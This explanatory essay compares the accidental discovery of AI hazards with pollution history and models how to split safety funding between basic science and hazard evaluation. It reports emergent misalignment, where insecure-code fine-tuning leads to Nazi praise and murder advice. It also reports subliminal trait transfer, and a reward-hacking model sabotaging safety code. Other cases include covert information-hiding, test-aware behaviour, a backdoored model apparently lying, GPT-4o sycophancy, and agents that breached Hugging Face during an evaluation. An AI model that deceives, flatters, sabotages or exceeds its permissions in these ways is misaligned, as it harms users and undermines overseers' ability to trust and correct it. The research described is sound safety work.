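Even the lower rate would have been easy to detect. If each answer has a 6 per cent chance of being misaligned, independently of the others, the chance of at least one misaligned answer is 46 per cent in ten answers and 95 per cent in fifty. Researchers needed a reason to ask a model that wrote bad code about unrelated subjects, such as whom it would invite to dinner, but they did not need any special instrument.

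GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and smaller model, showed the effect less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked for answers in the form of code. GPT-4.1, a newer model, showed it much more often. Evans recalled a rate of perhaps 60 per cent on the main questions, but wasn't sure. He suspects that weaker models don't detect what makes the insecure code deceptive.

Other bad examples can have a stronger effect. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, and the models gave malicious answers 40 per cent of the time. These datasets also made smaller models give malicious answers.

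### Was it an accident?

Betley called it "a totally accidental finding". Evans said the team had discovered it "in a way by accident" and that no theory had led them to look for it.

Truthful AI surveyed researchers before publishing, because scientists often claim afterwards that a surprising result was obvious. The researchers, who did not know the outcome, read a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

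Some people had come close to predicting this finding. Since 2023, writers on AI had speculated about a "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be good also makes it easier to bring out the opposite character. The commentator Gwern wondered whether the finding was the first hard evidence for the effect. Yandell Henderson's 1925 fear about leaded petrol was likewise a plausible worry that nobody had a test for.

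The team discovered this hazard while asking what models know about themselves, not whether bad behaviour spreads. As in the pollution cases, the researchers had a definite question and an expectation, and one result didn't match it.

But the finding came from a related field. Truthful AI exists to make AI safer, and it hoped to learn whether a model can tell when it is misaligned. This probably explains why its researchers recognized the hazard so quickly. Patterson took about fifteen years to go from finding stray lead in his laboratory to warning the public. Betley's team published its study of models' self-knowledge in January 2025 and its warning a month later.

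### Why bad code might produce a villain

In Evans's preferred explanation, a language model can imitate many characters, or personas, because its pretraining text contains so many, and the helpful assistant is one of them. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes the assistant more likely to write insecure code, and an easy way to do that is to make its character worse in general.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the narrower change might be less likely. Suppose the assistant starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious in general, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being malicious about code but kind about everything else, since very few people like that appear in books or on the internet. Suppose both malicious characters hide a flaw in their code 90 per cent of the time, and a helpful assistant does so 1 per cent of the time.

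- Each example of hidden flaws multiplies the odds of "malicious in general" against "helpful" by 90/1 = 90.
- After two examples, those odds have risen from about 1 in 1,000 to 8,100 in 1,000, or roughly 8 to 1.
- The general villain remains 1,000 times as likely as the specialist, however many examples follow, because both fit the examples equally well.

The same reasoning explains the classroom version. A helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a student who asked for it, so the examples aren't evidence that the assistant is unhelpful.

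This calculation would make a villain almost certain after a few examples, but fine-tuning does not literally perform it, and the real model gave normal answers most of the time. When asked about dinner guests, it sometimes chose leading Nazis and sometimes Gandhi and Martin Luther King. This may be partly because a malicious character can answer a neutral question innocently, but Evans says nobody fully understands the inconsistency.

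In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) identified patterns inside the models associated with a misaligned persona. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad medical advice strengthened these patterns, and further fine-tuning on good examples could reverse the change. They also produced misalignment in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their working.

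Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that models learn general misalignment more easily than the narrow kind, which fits the calculation above.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that fine-tuning simply wears away the safety training a model has already had. If so, a model that has never had such training should show no effect. But Evans reported in an April 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the effect does appear in models before they are trained on human preferences. The loss of safety training may therefore contribute, but it can't be the whole cause.

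### From the laboratory to models in use

Patterson and Lovelock measured pollution that already existed, whereas Betley's team created the fault it measured, in a model that nobody was using. The experiment showed that training can cause such a fault, but left open whether this happens by mistake.

Two later findings suggest that it can. Evans describes both in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from the summer of 2026. In the first, Anthropic researchers copied the company's normal method of training a model to program, in which the model earns a score for completing tasks. They included some tasks where the model could get the score by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in ways unrelated to programming. When the researchers gave it real work on the code for a safety project, it sometimes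 tried to sabotage the work.

The other finding concerns "helpful-only" models, which AI companies train to answer every request, including dangerous ones. The companies use them only internally, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. Researchers found that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models had become somewhat malicious themselves, which Anthropic had not intended or realised. The fault was therefore in a tool used to study hazards, as it was when dirty glassware distorted measurements of lead.

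Truthful AI has since looked for the effect deliberately, as Patricia Hunt did with bisphenol A after the accident with her mouse cages. It found that several apparent fixes mostly hide the problem. In one experiment, it trained a model on recipes, and only those containing fish or seafood included an undisclosed poison. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. An ordinary safety test would probably miss this behavior because it would not include questions about the sea.

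The group made another accidental finding while investigating some odd results. It fine-tuned a model to answer questions about birds using obsolete 19th-century names. After about 200 examples, the model began to behave as if it were the 19th century. It named the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressed old-fashioned views about women. The effect does not occur in every model, and the harm is mild, but a developer could easily cause it with harmless data.

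### Owls in the numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Developers often train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" to get a cheaper model, a method called distillation. Alex Cloud, Minh Le, Evans and their colleagues studied what else the student picks up. They released their results in 2025, and *Nature* published them in April 2026.

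Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1, the teacher model, to like owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers and asked it for its favourite animal. The student named the owl over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

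The researchers then used a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The student still became misaligned. The title of Live Science's article *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* comes from one of the student's answers.

Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suggested in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that the numbers might have contained hints the filter missed. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not identify which ones came from an owl-loving teacher. The transfer also works mainly when teacher and student are versions of the same model. If the numbers had some general association with owls, a student from another company should have picked it up too.

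The researchers also showed mathematically why a shared starting point matters. In outline, suppose a small amount of training turns the starting model into the teacher by changing its internal numbers by d. The teacher's output on some prompt then differs from the original's by about Jd, where J records how much each output changes when each internal number changes. Training a student to copy that output for one small step changes its internal numbers by eJᵀJd, where e is a small positive number. To see whether the two changes point the same way, multiply them together:

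d · (eJᵀJd) = e|Jd|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. If the teacher's change was a step towards liking owls, the student either steps in the same direction or does not move. The proof does not apply to two unrelated models, because their internal numbers and J are different. It also does not strictly cover the main owl experiment, in which the researchers gave the teacher an instruction instead of retraining it.

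Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, propose a more specific mechanism: a model's word for owl is entangled with particular numbers, so making one more likely also makes the others more likely. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) questions how general the effect is and attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Evans says the effect also occurs in tiny networks that recognise handwriting, which would be hard to attribute to a method for adapting large models.

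It is less clear how the team first noticed subliminal learning than how it first noticed emergent misalignment. Evans explained subliminal learning to 80,000 Hours without saying how it was discovered. What a student model learns from a teacher model is a basic science question, but the experiments with a misaligned teacher and filtered data were aimed at a danger, since developers may rely on such filters to keep bad behaviour out of new models.

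Researchers at Google DeepMind found something similar during ordinary development. Google's Gemini models tended to deny that the year was 2026, and this tendency could pass from one model to another even after the researchers had filtered out examples of it. Evans thinks the cause was probably subtle hints in the remaining text, because the two models did not share a starting point.

### An instrument without a harm

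In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a better example of research that wasn't looking for a hazard. They wanted to know which of the things going on inside a model it can put into words.

MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains a new tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how much each internal pattern affects what the model will eventually write, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts the model is ready to express. The researchers who developed it call these concepts the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of consciousness, which holds that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic.

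In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, ask whether Claude is conscious, not whether it is dangerous.

The central finding is about how a model is organised, so it has not exposed a harm as Betley's experiment did, but it may help find one. Lovelock's detector existed for about a decade before he used it to measure CFCs. Similarly, a tool that detects concepts a model has not yet written down might reveal a plan to deceive. Evans says that current methods for looking inside a model can't reliably show whether it is aligned, so safety researchers still depend on questioning it.

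Companies already use such methods to some extent. When Anthropic releases a model, it reports on internal signs of deception or desperation that appeared during testing. This is targeted research that uses tools from basic science, and its value depends on how well those tools work.

### Testers, users and a victim

People have also found important faults by testing for danger or by using a product. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of covert behaviour, such as a model hiding relevant information from its user. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid this behaviour, its rate in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

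They also found that models increasingly mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and that models behaved better when they mentioned this. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside tests. This finding came from aimed research and revealed a weakness in such research that the people doing it needed to know about.

In March 2024 Alex Albert of Anthropic reported an early sign that a model could be aware of being tested, which the company had noticed by accident while measuring recall. Anthropic had hidden a sentence about pizza toppings in a mass of unrelated documents to see whether its Claude 3 Opus model could find it. The model found the sentence and added that somebody might have put it there to test whether it was paying attention.

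OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised even terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company reported that its routine tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery.

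Researchers had been publishing on flattery by language models, under the name sycophancy, since at least 2023. Because the hazard was already known, nobody needed basic science to discover it, but OpenAI did need to test for it. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a funder's research agenda for 2026, criticizes developers for finding failures after release and then patching the symptoms.

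On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. According to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20.

In the table, proof means showing that the fault is real, which is easier than showing how much damage it has done.

| Finding | What people were doing | Detection | Recognition | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
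| Emergent misalignment | Studying whether models can describe their behaviour | Truthful AI, from a low self-rating | Truthful AI, soon afterwards | Controlled experiments and replications, 2025 |
| 19th-century persona | Investigating other odd results | Truthful AI | Truthful AI | Partial, since it varies between models |
| Subliminal learning | Studying what students learn from teachers | Cloud's team | Cloud's team | Experiments in 2025, though the cause is disputed |
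| Malicious helpful-only models | Studying models made for hazard evaluation | Researchers, by 2026 | The same researchers | Tests of the models' attitudes |
| Awareness of being tested | Testing recall, then testing for deception | Anthropic, 2024 | Safety researchers, by 2025 | Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025 |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Using ChatGPT | Some testers, then users, April 2025 | Users | OpenAI's review, May 2025 |
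| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Running its own systems | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| J-space | Studying how models are organised | No harm in the main finding | – | – |

Both of the clearest accidental discoveries happened at the same small nonprofit, whose staff were trained to recognize a danger and willing to say how they had found it. The table doesn't include anyone who, like Patterson, came from a distant field and found a serious fault while studying something unrelated to safety. Large language models have been in wide use only since late 2022, so there has been little time for such a case to appear. The selection effect also applies to these stories.

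### Where pollutants and models differ

Lead stays in the soil and CFC-12 stays in the air for a century, so scientists can still find them long after their release. AI companies replace their models within months. When Evans discussed the February 2025 results that June, OpenAI was already offering a newer model than the one his team had used. A fault that exists in only one model may disappear, along with the evidence of it, before anyone finds it.

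Faults that come from the way developers train models tend to last longer. Emergent misalignment was stronger in the newer model, and subliminal learning might let a trait outlive the model that first had it. Cloud's team warned that a model misaligned at any stage of development could pass the misalignment to later versions through the data it generates. Models that anyone can download also remain available after their developers have moved on to newer ones.

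A bigger difference is that outsiders can study the most capable AI models only as far as the companies allow. Patterson needed nobody's permission to collect snow or seawater, and any laboratory that learned to keep its samples clean could have checked his results. Truthful AI could fine-tune GPT-4o because OpenAI sold that as a service, but it could not have discovered the problem with Anthropic's helpful-only models, which are not available outside the company. The critics who challenged subliminal learning had to test their explanation on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

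AI models also leave no record of their past comparable to the Greenland ice. A company may keep its old models, but an outsider who suspects a change can't count on being able to test the version from two years ago.

In other ways models are much easier to study. Herbert Needleman could not give lead to one group of children and withhold it from another, which left his results open to dispute. Betley's team could train two copies of the same model on data that differed only in whether the code was secure, then compare their answers. It could also test the original model, whereas Patterson never found a living person free of industrial lead. Since other groups could run the same experiment on open models, they confirmed the effect within months.

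Results vary from one run to the next, even when only the order of the training examples changes, so researchers have to repeat their experiments and average the results. But repeating an experiment costs much less than sending a ship to the Antarctic.

A model can also give misleading readings by responding to the test, which a chemical can't do. Truthful AI trained one model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared, and then asked it whether it had a hidden trigger. Other models with triggers tended to report having one more often than models without them, but this one did so less often. When the researchers threatened it with a severe penalty for lying, its answers changed. Evans took this as some evidence that it had been lying before, although he found the results confusing. Patterson got rid of his misleading readings by cleaning his laboratory, but a cleaner laboratory would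 not stop a model from responding to the test.

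## Whether to move money from hazard evaluation to basic science of AI models

The fifth premise in the argument for AI funders is that additional money would uncover more hazards if spent on basic science of AI models than on hazard evaluation. To test this, a funder would want to know how much each field already receives, since additional money usually achieves more in a neglected field than in a crowded one. Funders publish a good deal about how much they give, but very little about how they divide it between these two kinds of work.

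### Who pays for AI safety research

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

Governments pay mainly for testing. Britain's AI Security Institute examines new models, often before their release. DSIT, the ministry that runs it, plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30, down from £66 million. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has much less. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the real figure nearer $15 million because of a government loan, and estimates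 that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. NIST, the centre's parent agency, proposes $28 million for fiscal 2027 in its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026).

The British institute also runs a grant programme, the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants in February 2026 and put the total at £27 million. The backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million. More than 800 applicants competed for the money. The institute promised another round that summer, but a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

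The AI companies have a smaller joint fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. More than $5 million of that had just gone to 11 grantees. Seven of the 11 project titles describe a test, benchmark, measurement or simulated attack.

No reliable total exists. The closest is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its estimates for individual funders add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but many of them are guesses. For example, the $350 million forecast for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy is double a half-year estimate. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $400 million, while Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million for a range of work that may be narrower.

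Some of the money also appears twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a research nonprofit, lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund among its backers. Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to those funders' totals would count the same dollars again. The bulletin also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which may be the largest amount.

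### Sorting the projects

Even with a complete total, a funder would struggle to divide it into basic science and hazard evaluation, as four projects show. Two come from Brooks (2026), *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, which describes Canada's share of the Alignment Project. The last comes from Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

| Project | Question | Kind |
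|---|---|---|
| Yonatan Kahn, University of Toronto | How do models learn and generalise? | Basic science |
| SecureBio | Can AI agents carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm? | Hazard evaluation |
| Bei Jiang, University of Alberta | How can testers estimate failure rates too low to observe? | Both |
| Resolution | Can researchers become much more confident that a powerful model is aligned, or show why that is hard? | Neither |

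Kahn's project resembles the work in which Clair Patterson discovered lead contamination. Kahn plans to train models on simulated particle-physics data. Because he knows how the data were generated, he can check whether a model has learned their true structure, much as Patterson could check his zircon measurements against the known age of the granite.

Resolution is looking for a remedy for a danger that people have already identified, so its work isn't basic science. It isn't hazard evaluation either, because it doesn't test models. Its $160 million grant is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made. Much of the money in AI safety may therefore go to neither field.

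Government budgets are just as hard to divide between hazard evaluation and basic science. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request to congressional budget leaders, notes that Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement science, including $10 million for the testing centre. The remaining $45 million could cover both basic science and work on better tests.

### The case for basic science

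Hazard evaluations cover only dangers that someone has already identified, and they may not cover even those very well. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* explains that tests often fail where people need them most: when a model meets conditions unlike those of the test, works on a long task, uses other software, or has been trained hard towards a goal. Developers can also train a model to pass a particular test without making it safer. A funder who pays for more tests of the same kind will get more results with the same weakness.

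Understanding how models work, by contrast, could help with many tests at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes this case for interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. People discover jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safety training, only by trial and error. If researchers knew how a model stores and retrieves dangerous knowledge, they might block whole families of jailbreaks instead of one at a time. The memo draws on a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who compared interpretability to a medical scanner and argued that each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's faults.

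A company can sell a more capable model, but a better understanding of models benefits everyone, including its competitors. Schmidt Sciences therefore concludes that companies will underinvest in this research and that philanthropists should pay academics and nonprofits to do it. OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument. When it gave money to the Alignment Project, it said that outside researchers should explore "blue-sky ideas" and work that would matter even if today's methods stopped working, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

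These are good reasons to fund work on understanding models, but they support research with no specific target less than they seem to. The Federation of American Scientists lists three uses for interpretability, all of which fix known problems: correcting outdated facts in a model, making it forget secrets, and blocking jailbreaks. Schmidt Sciences compares AI development to alchemy and wants to know why models learn what they do, but in its agenda it organises this work around misalignment, a known danger, and treats better evaluation as one of its main aims. Neither organisation asks funders to take money away from hazard evaluation.

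### The case for hazard evaluation

A company that must decide next month whether to release a model needs to know whether the model can help someone make a weapon or break into a network. A study of how models represent numbers will not answer that question. The Surgeon General's committee on leaded petrol was in a similar position. Its study was too narrow, but research on the age of meteorites would not have answered its question either.

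The known dangers have also become much more immediate. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Representative Jay Obernolte argued that the attack showed how urgent the American testing centre's work was. FedScoop reports that he had proposed raising the centre's budget tenfold, to $100 million. The attack is an awkward example for supporters of testing, because METR, one of the groups that investigated it, found that the agents had been taking part in a hacking evaluation. An evaluation can itself do harm if the testers do not contain it properly, so part of the money for evaluation should go to making the tests safe.

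AI companies have also made promises that depend on evaluators. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. That month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for outside auditors. Evaluators need trained staff, secure computers and enough money to say no to a client. If evaluators lack these, the companies could formally keep their promises but learn little.

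More money would not remove every obstacle. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. The American centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. An evaluator who finds, and perhaps proves, a serious fault does not protect the public if they can't tell anyone outside the company.

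Hazard evaluation also has recurring costs that basic science mostly avoids. A chemist who has shown that CFC-12 doesn't poison guinea pigs doesn't need to repeat the experiment each year, but AI tests need repeating because a new model may fail one that its predecessor passed. Some of the spending on evaluation therefore maintains protection that people already have, and they would lose it if a funder cut that spending.

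### Research with a use in mind

Donald Stokes, an American political scientist, argued in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) that research can be both basic and practical. He classified research by whether it seeks basic understanding and, separately, whether the researcher has a use in mind. Niels Bohr studied the atom to understand it, with no use in view. Thomas Edison wanted products and cared little why they worked. Louis Pasteur wanted both understanding and practical results, and he studied how microbes live partly because brewers and distillers needed to know why their batches spoiled.

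Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards Pasteur's way of working. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and his colleagues announced that they had largely given up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They pick a problem that matters for safety, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on a practical task. They still allow curiosity-driven work, but want researchers to limit the time they spend on it and then test what they have learned.

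Earlier in 2025 the team had tried to spot harmful requests using sparse autoencoders, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct features. It was disappointed with the tool, because a much simpler method did better. This gives funders reason to doubt that a deep understanding of models will quickly improve safety tests. But the experiment measured how well the tool detected a known harm, so it is weak evidence about whether such tools would reveal an unknown one.

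Evaluation itself needs this kind of research. Schmidt Sciences wants to fund tests that measure what they are meant to measure (construct validity) and whose results predict what the model does in real use (predictive validity). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press an example. Testers used to judge an AI agent that books flights by whether it had booked the right one. An agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way, which a tester would see only by examining every step.

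Jiang's project deals with failures that are too rare to observe. If a model fails once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. One way statisticians reduce the number of attempts is to split the failure into stages. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agent leaks a company's data only if it finds a password, then uses it, then sends the files out, and that each step happens one time in a hundred once the previous one has happened. A tester who starts 3,000 runs at each stage should see about thirty examples of each step, enough to estimate the three rates roughly. Multiplying the rates gives an estimate of about one in a million, using 9,000 runs instead of several million.

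This only works if the tester already knows the stages. Splitting would not have helped anyone discover that training a model on insecure code can make it praise Nazis, because nobody had imagined that one could lead to the other. Research in Pasteur's style can greatly improve the tests for known dangers, but researchers still need another way to find new ones.

### Objections to spending more on basic science

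There may be too little time for basic science to pay off. For lead, more than thirty years passed between detection and proof. Coefficient Giving thinks AI could transform society within the next few years, and Resolution expects that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might arrive as soon. The Federation of American Scientists reports that AI companies expect to need five to ten years to reliably understand how their models work, while some forecasters expected AI with human-level abilities as early as 2027.

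But research can produce useful findings before anyone has a complete understanding. The research group Truthful AI was able to warn people about emergent misalignment without fully understanding it. Lack of time is a strong objection to projects that are useful only when finished, such as a complete account of how a large model works, but a weaker objection to cheap experiments that might produce a surprise at any point.

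Basic science may also help companies build more powerful models, which is a drawback. For example, as part of the Alignment Project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying the procedure that adjusts a model during training. They hope to make its results easier to predict, but UK AISI says they will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance.

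Funding basic science of AI models could speed up the development of their capabilities. Most academic grants would probably add little to what companies already spend on this, but a good idea about training may matter more because it costs a company almost nothing to copy. Hazard evaluation carries a milder form of the same risk, since a hard test of hacking skill gives developers something to train towards. A funder could reduce the risk by favoring research on what a model has learned over research on how to make it learn faster.

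Another objection is that outsiders can't examine the models that matter most. Companies have some reason to admit evaluators, because governments and customers want assurance. UK AISI, for example, tells potential recruits that it has access to leading models before release and privileged access to how companies develop them. A scientist with no particular danger in mind has a much weaker claim to access, so a funder who moved money to basic science might end up funding research on older or smaller models.

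Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, partly solve the problem of access. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for safety work on such models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). But emergent misalignment was weaker or absent in some smaller models, so a scientist who worked only on those might have missed it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests research agreements between companies, government laboratories and interpretability groups. These could give basic scientists some of the access that evaluators have.

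A chance finding does little good if nobody follows it up. Warren Guy found PFAS in people's blood 25 years before 3M announced that it would withdraw some of its products. AI safety has more people whose job is to notice problems. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the incident. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and had given it $36 million the previous November. Redwood could help quickly because a funder had paid for a skilled team before anyone knew about the incident.

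Good researchers may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a lack of staff time is the main limit on its own grants. The Alignment Project funded 60 of the 101 applicants on its shortlist, so its rejection of more than 700 applicants overall may not mean that it lacked money. If good researchers are the limit, moving a million dollars from one field to the other might raise salaries without helping anyone find another harm.

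### Dividing 100 units of money

A simple model shows how the choice depends on facts that nobody has. Suppose there are ten serious harms that someone has already named and ten that nobody has thought of. Hazard evaluation finds only the first ten, and basic science finds only the second. A funder has 100 units of money and spends T on evaluation and S on basic science. The expected number of harms found is:

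10(1 − e^(−aT)) + 10(1 − e^(−bS)), with T + S = 100

Here a is roughly the share of the remaining named harms that one unit of spending on evaluation finds, and b is roughly the share of the remaining unnamed harms that one unit of spending on basic science finds. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns, because each discovery leaves fewer harms to find.

The best split is the one at which the last unit in each field finds equally much. Otherwise the funder could do better by moving a unit across. That condition is ae^(−aT) = be^(−bS), which gives:

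T = (ln(a/b) + 100b) / (a + b)

Suppose a is 0.05, so the first unit of evaluation finds about half a harm. If b is 0.01, the best split is about 43 units for evaluation and 57 for basic science. If b is 0.002, the best split is about 66 units for evaluation and 34 for basic science. The table shows the number of harms found under several splits.

| Evaluation / basic science | If b = 0.01 | If b = 0.002 |
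|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 90 / 10 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| 66 / 34 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 50 / 50 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| 43 / 57 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| 0 / 100 | 6.3 | 1.8 |

Nobody has measured b for AI or any other field. In this model, a funder who doesn't know b loses little by splitting the money evenly between evaluation and basic science. Spending everything on basic science is by far the worst choice. Spending everything on evaluation is a serious mistake if b is 0.01 but hardly matters if b is 0.002.

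Basic science should also get a larger share as total funding grows, and Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024. If b is 0.01, the first 32 units should all go to evaluation, because until then another unit of evaluation finds more than the first unit of basic science would. If b is 0.002, the same is true of the first 64.

The model leaves out several things that would change the answer:

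- New AI models need new tests, so the named harms never stay found. This favours evaluation.
- Findings from basic science may come too late. If only half of them arrive in time to be useful and b is 0.01, the best split moves from 43/57 to 55/45. If one in ten does, it moves to 82/18.
- Basic science may improve the tests. Suppose each unit of evaluation becomes 1 per cent more effective for every unit spent on basic science. Even if b is only 0.002, the best split then moves from 66/34 to about 44/56.

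The last adjustment is as large as the difference between the two values of b, so a funder might have good reason to pay for basic science that improves evaluation, even if it rarely uncovers a new harm by itself. The disappointing results at Google DeepMind suggest that funders shouldn't assume basic science will improve evaluation.

### If AI does the research

AI models can now do some of a researcher's work, which could make one kind of research cheaper than the other. Resolution plans to use them to help with alignment theory, arguing that they have recently become good enough to make real progress there and that theory offers more ways to check an answer than experiments that only try to raise a score. For instance, a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

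Hazard evaluation should also be fairly easy to automate where the result is clear, such as whether an agent breaks into a test network. Finding something nobody was looking for may be harder. Jan Betley saw a model rate its own alignment at 40 out of 100 and wondered whether the rating was true. An automated researcher told to study attitudes to risk might record the 40 and go on to the next question. But it could also run thousands of small experiments that no person would have time for, and some would give odd results.

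The model in the previous section gives a slightly surprising answer about the money. Starting from a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, suppose AI makes some of the research three times as productive:

| What becomes three times as productive | Best split, evaluation / basic science |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 / 57 |
| Evaluation | 23 / 77 |
| Basic science | 44 / 56 |
| Both | 26 / 74 |

When evaluation gets cheaper, money shifts towards basic science because evaluators get through the ten named harms sooner, but the split barely changes when basic science gets cheaper. Both results assume that the list of named harms is short and fixed. If cheap experiments keep revealing new dangers, evaluators will have more to do.

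Automation would also make some older problems worse. A fault in an AI model that helps run an experiment could contaminate the results. And if experiments become cheap while experienced people remain scarce, more odd results will go unexamined.

### Giving money in a way that helps discovery

The histories of lead and CFCs are a better guide to how funders might give money than to how they should divide it. The Atomic Energy Commission let Sherwood Rowland spend part of a radioactivity grant on studying what happens to CFCs. AI funders have become faster. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This speed helps researchers who already have a new question, but those who find a better question halfway through a grant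 need flexibility. The AI Safety Fund is becoming less flexible, since the Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that deal with urgent problems.

Funders could also set money aside for investigating anomalies. An evaluator with a contract to test for hacking may notice some other strange behavior in a model but have no budget to find out why it happens. Checking may cost very little. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the crowdfunding platform Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, or roughly $26,000 each, and can pay within days. A funder of hazard evaluation could reserve a few per cent of each contract for following up anomalies, and ask for a list of results that the testers couldn't explain. This arrangement would have suited Sören Jensen, who found PCBs while looking for DDT. It would also give funders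 their first real data on how often such results lead to the discovery of a harm.

Meetings across fields can bring one scientist's measurement to another who knows what to do with it. Rowland, for example, heard early about James Lovelock's CFC readings at a workshop. AI researchers publish within weeks, so they need early news less than they need an audience that would see a result differently. FAR.AI plans to hold its Alignment Workshop three times a year instead of twice, but most people who attend a meeting on alignment already know the main dangers.

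The Alignment Project may have a better approach. It gives grants to mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, and UK AISI offers them an experienced alignment researcher to discuss their ideas with. An outsider who measures something odd can then ask that researcher whether it might be dangerous, an option Lovelock apparently lacked in 1973.

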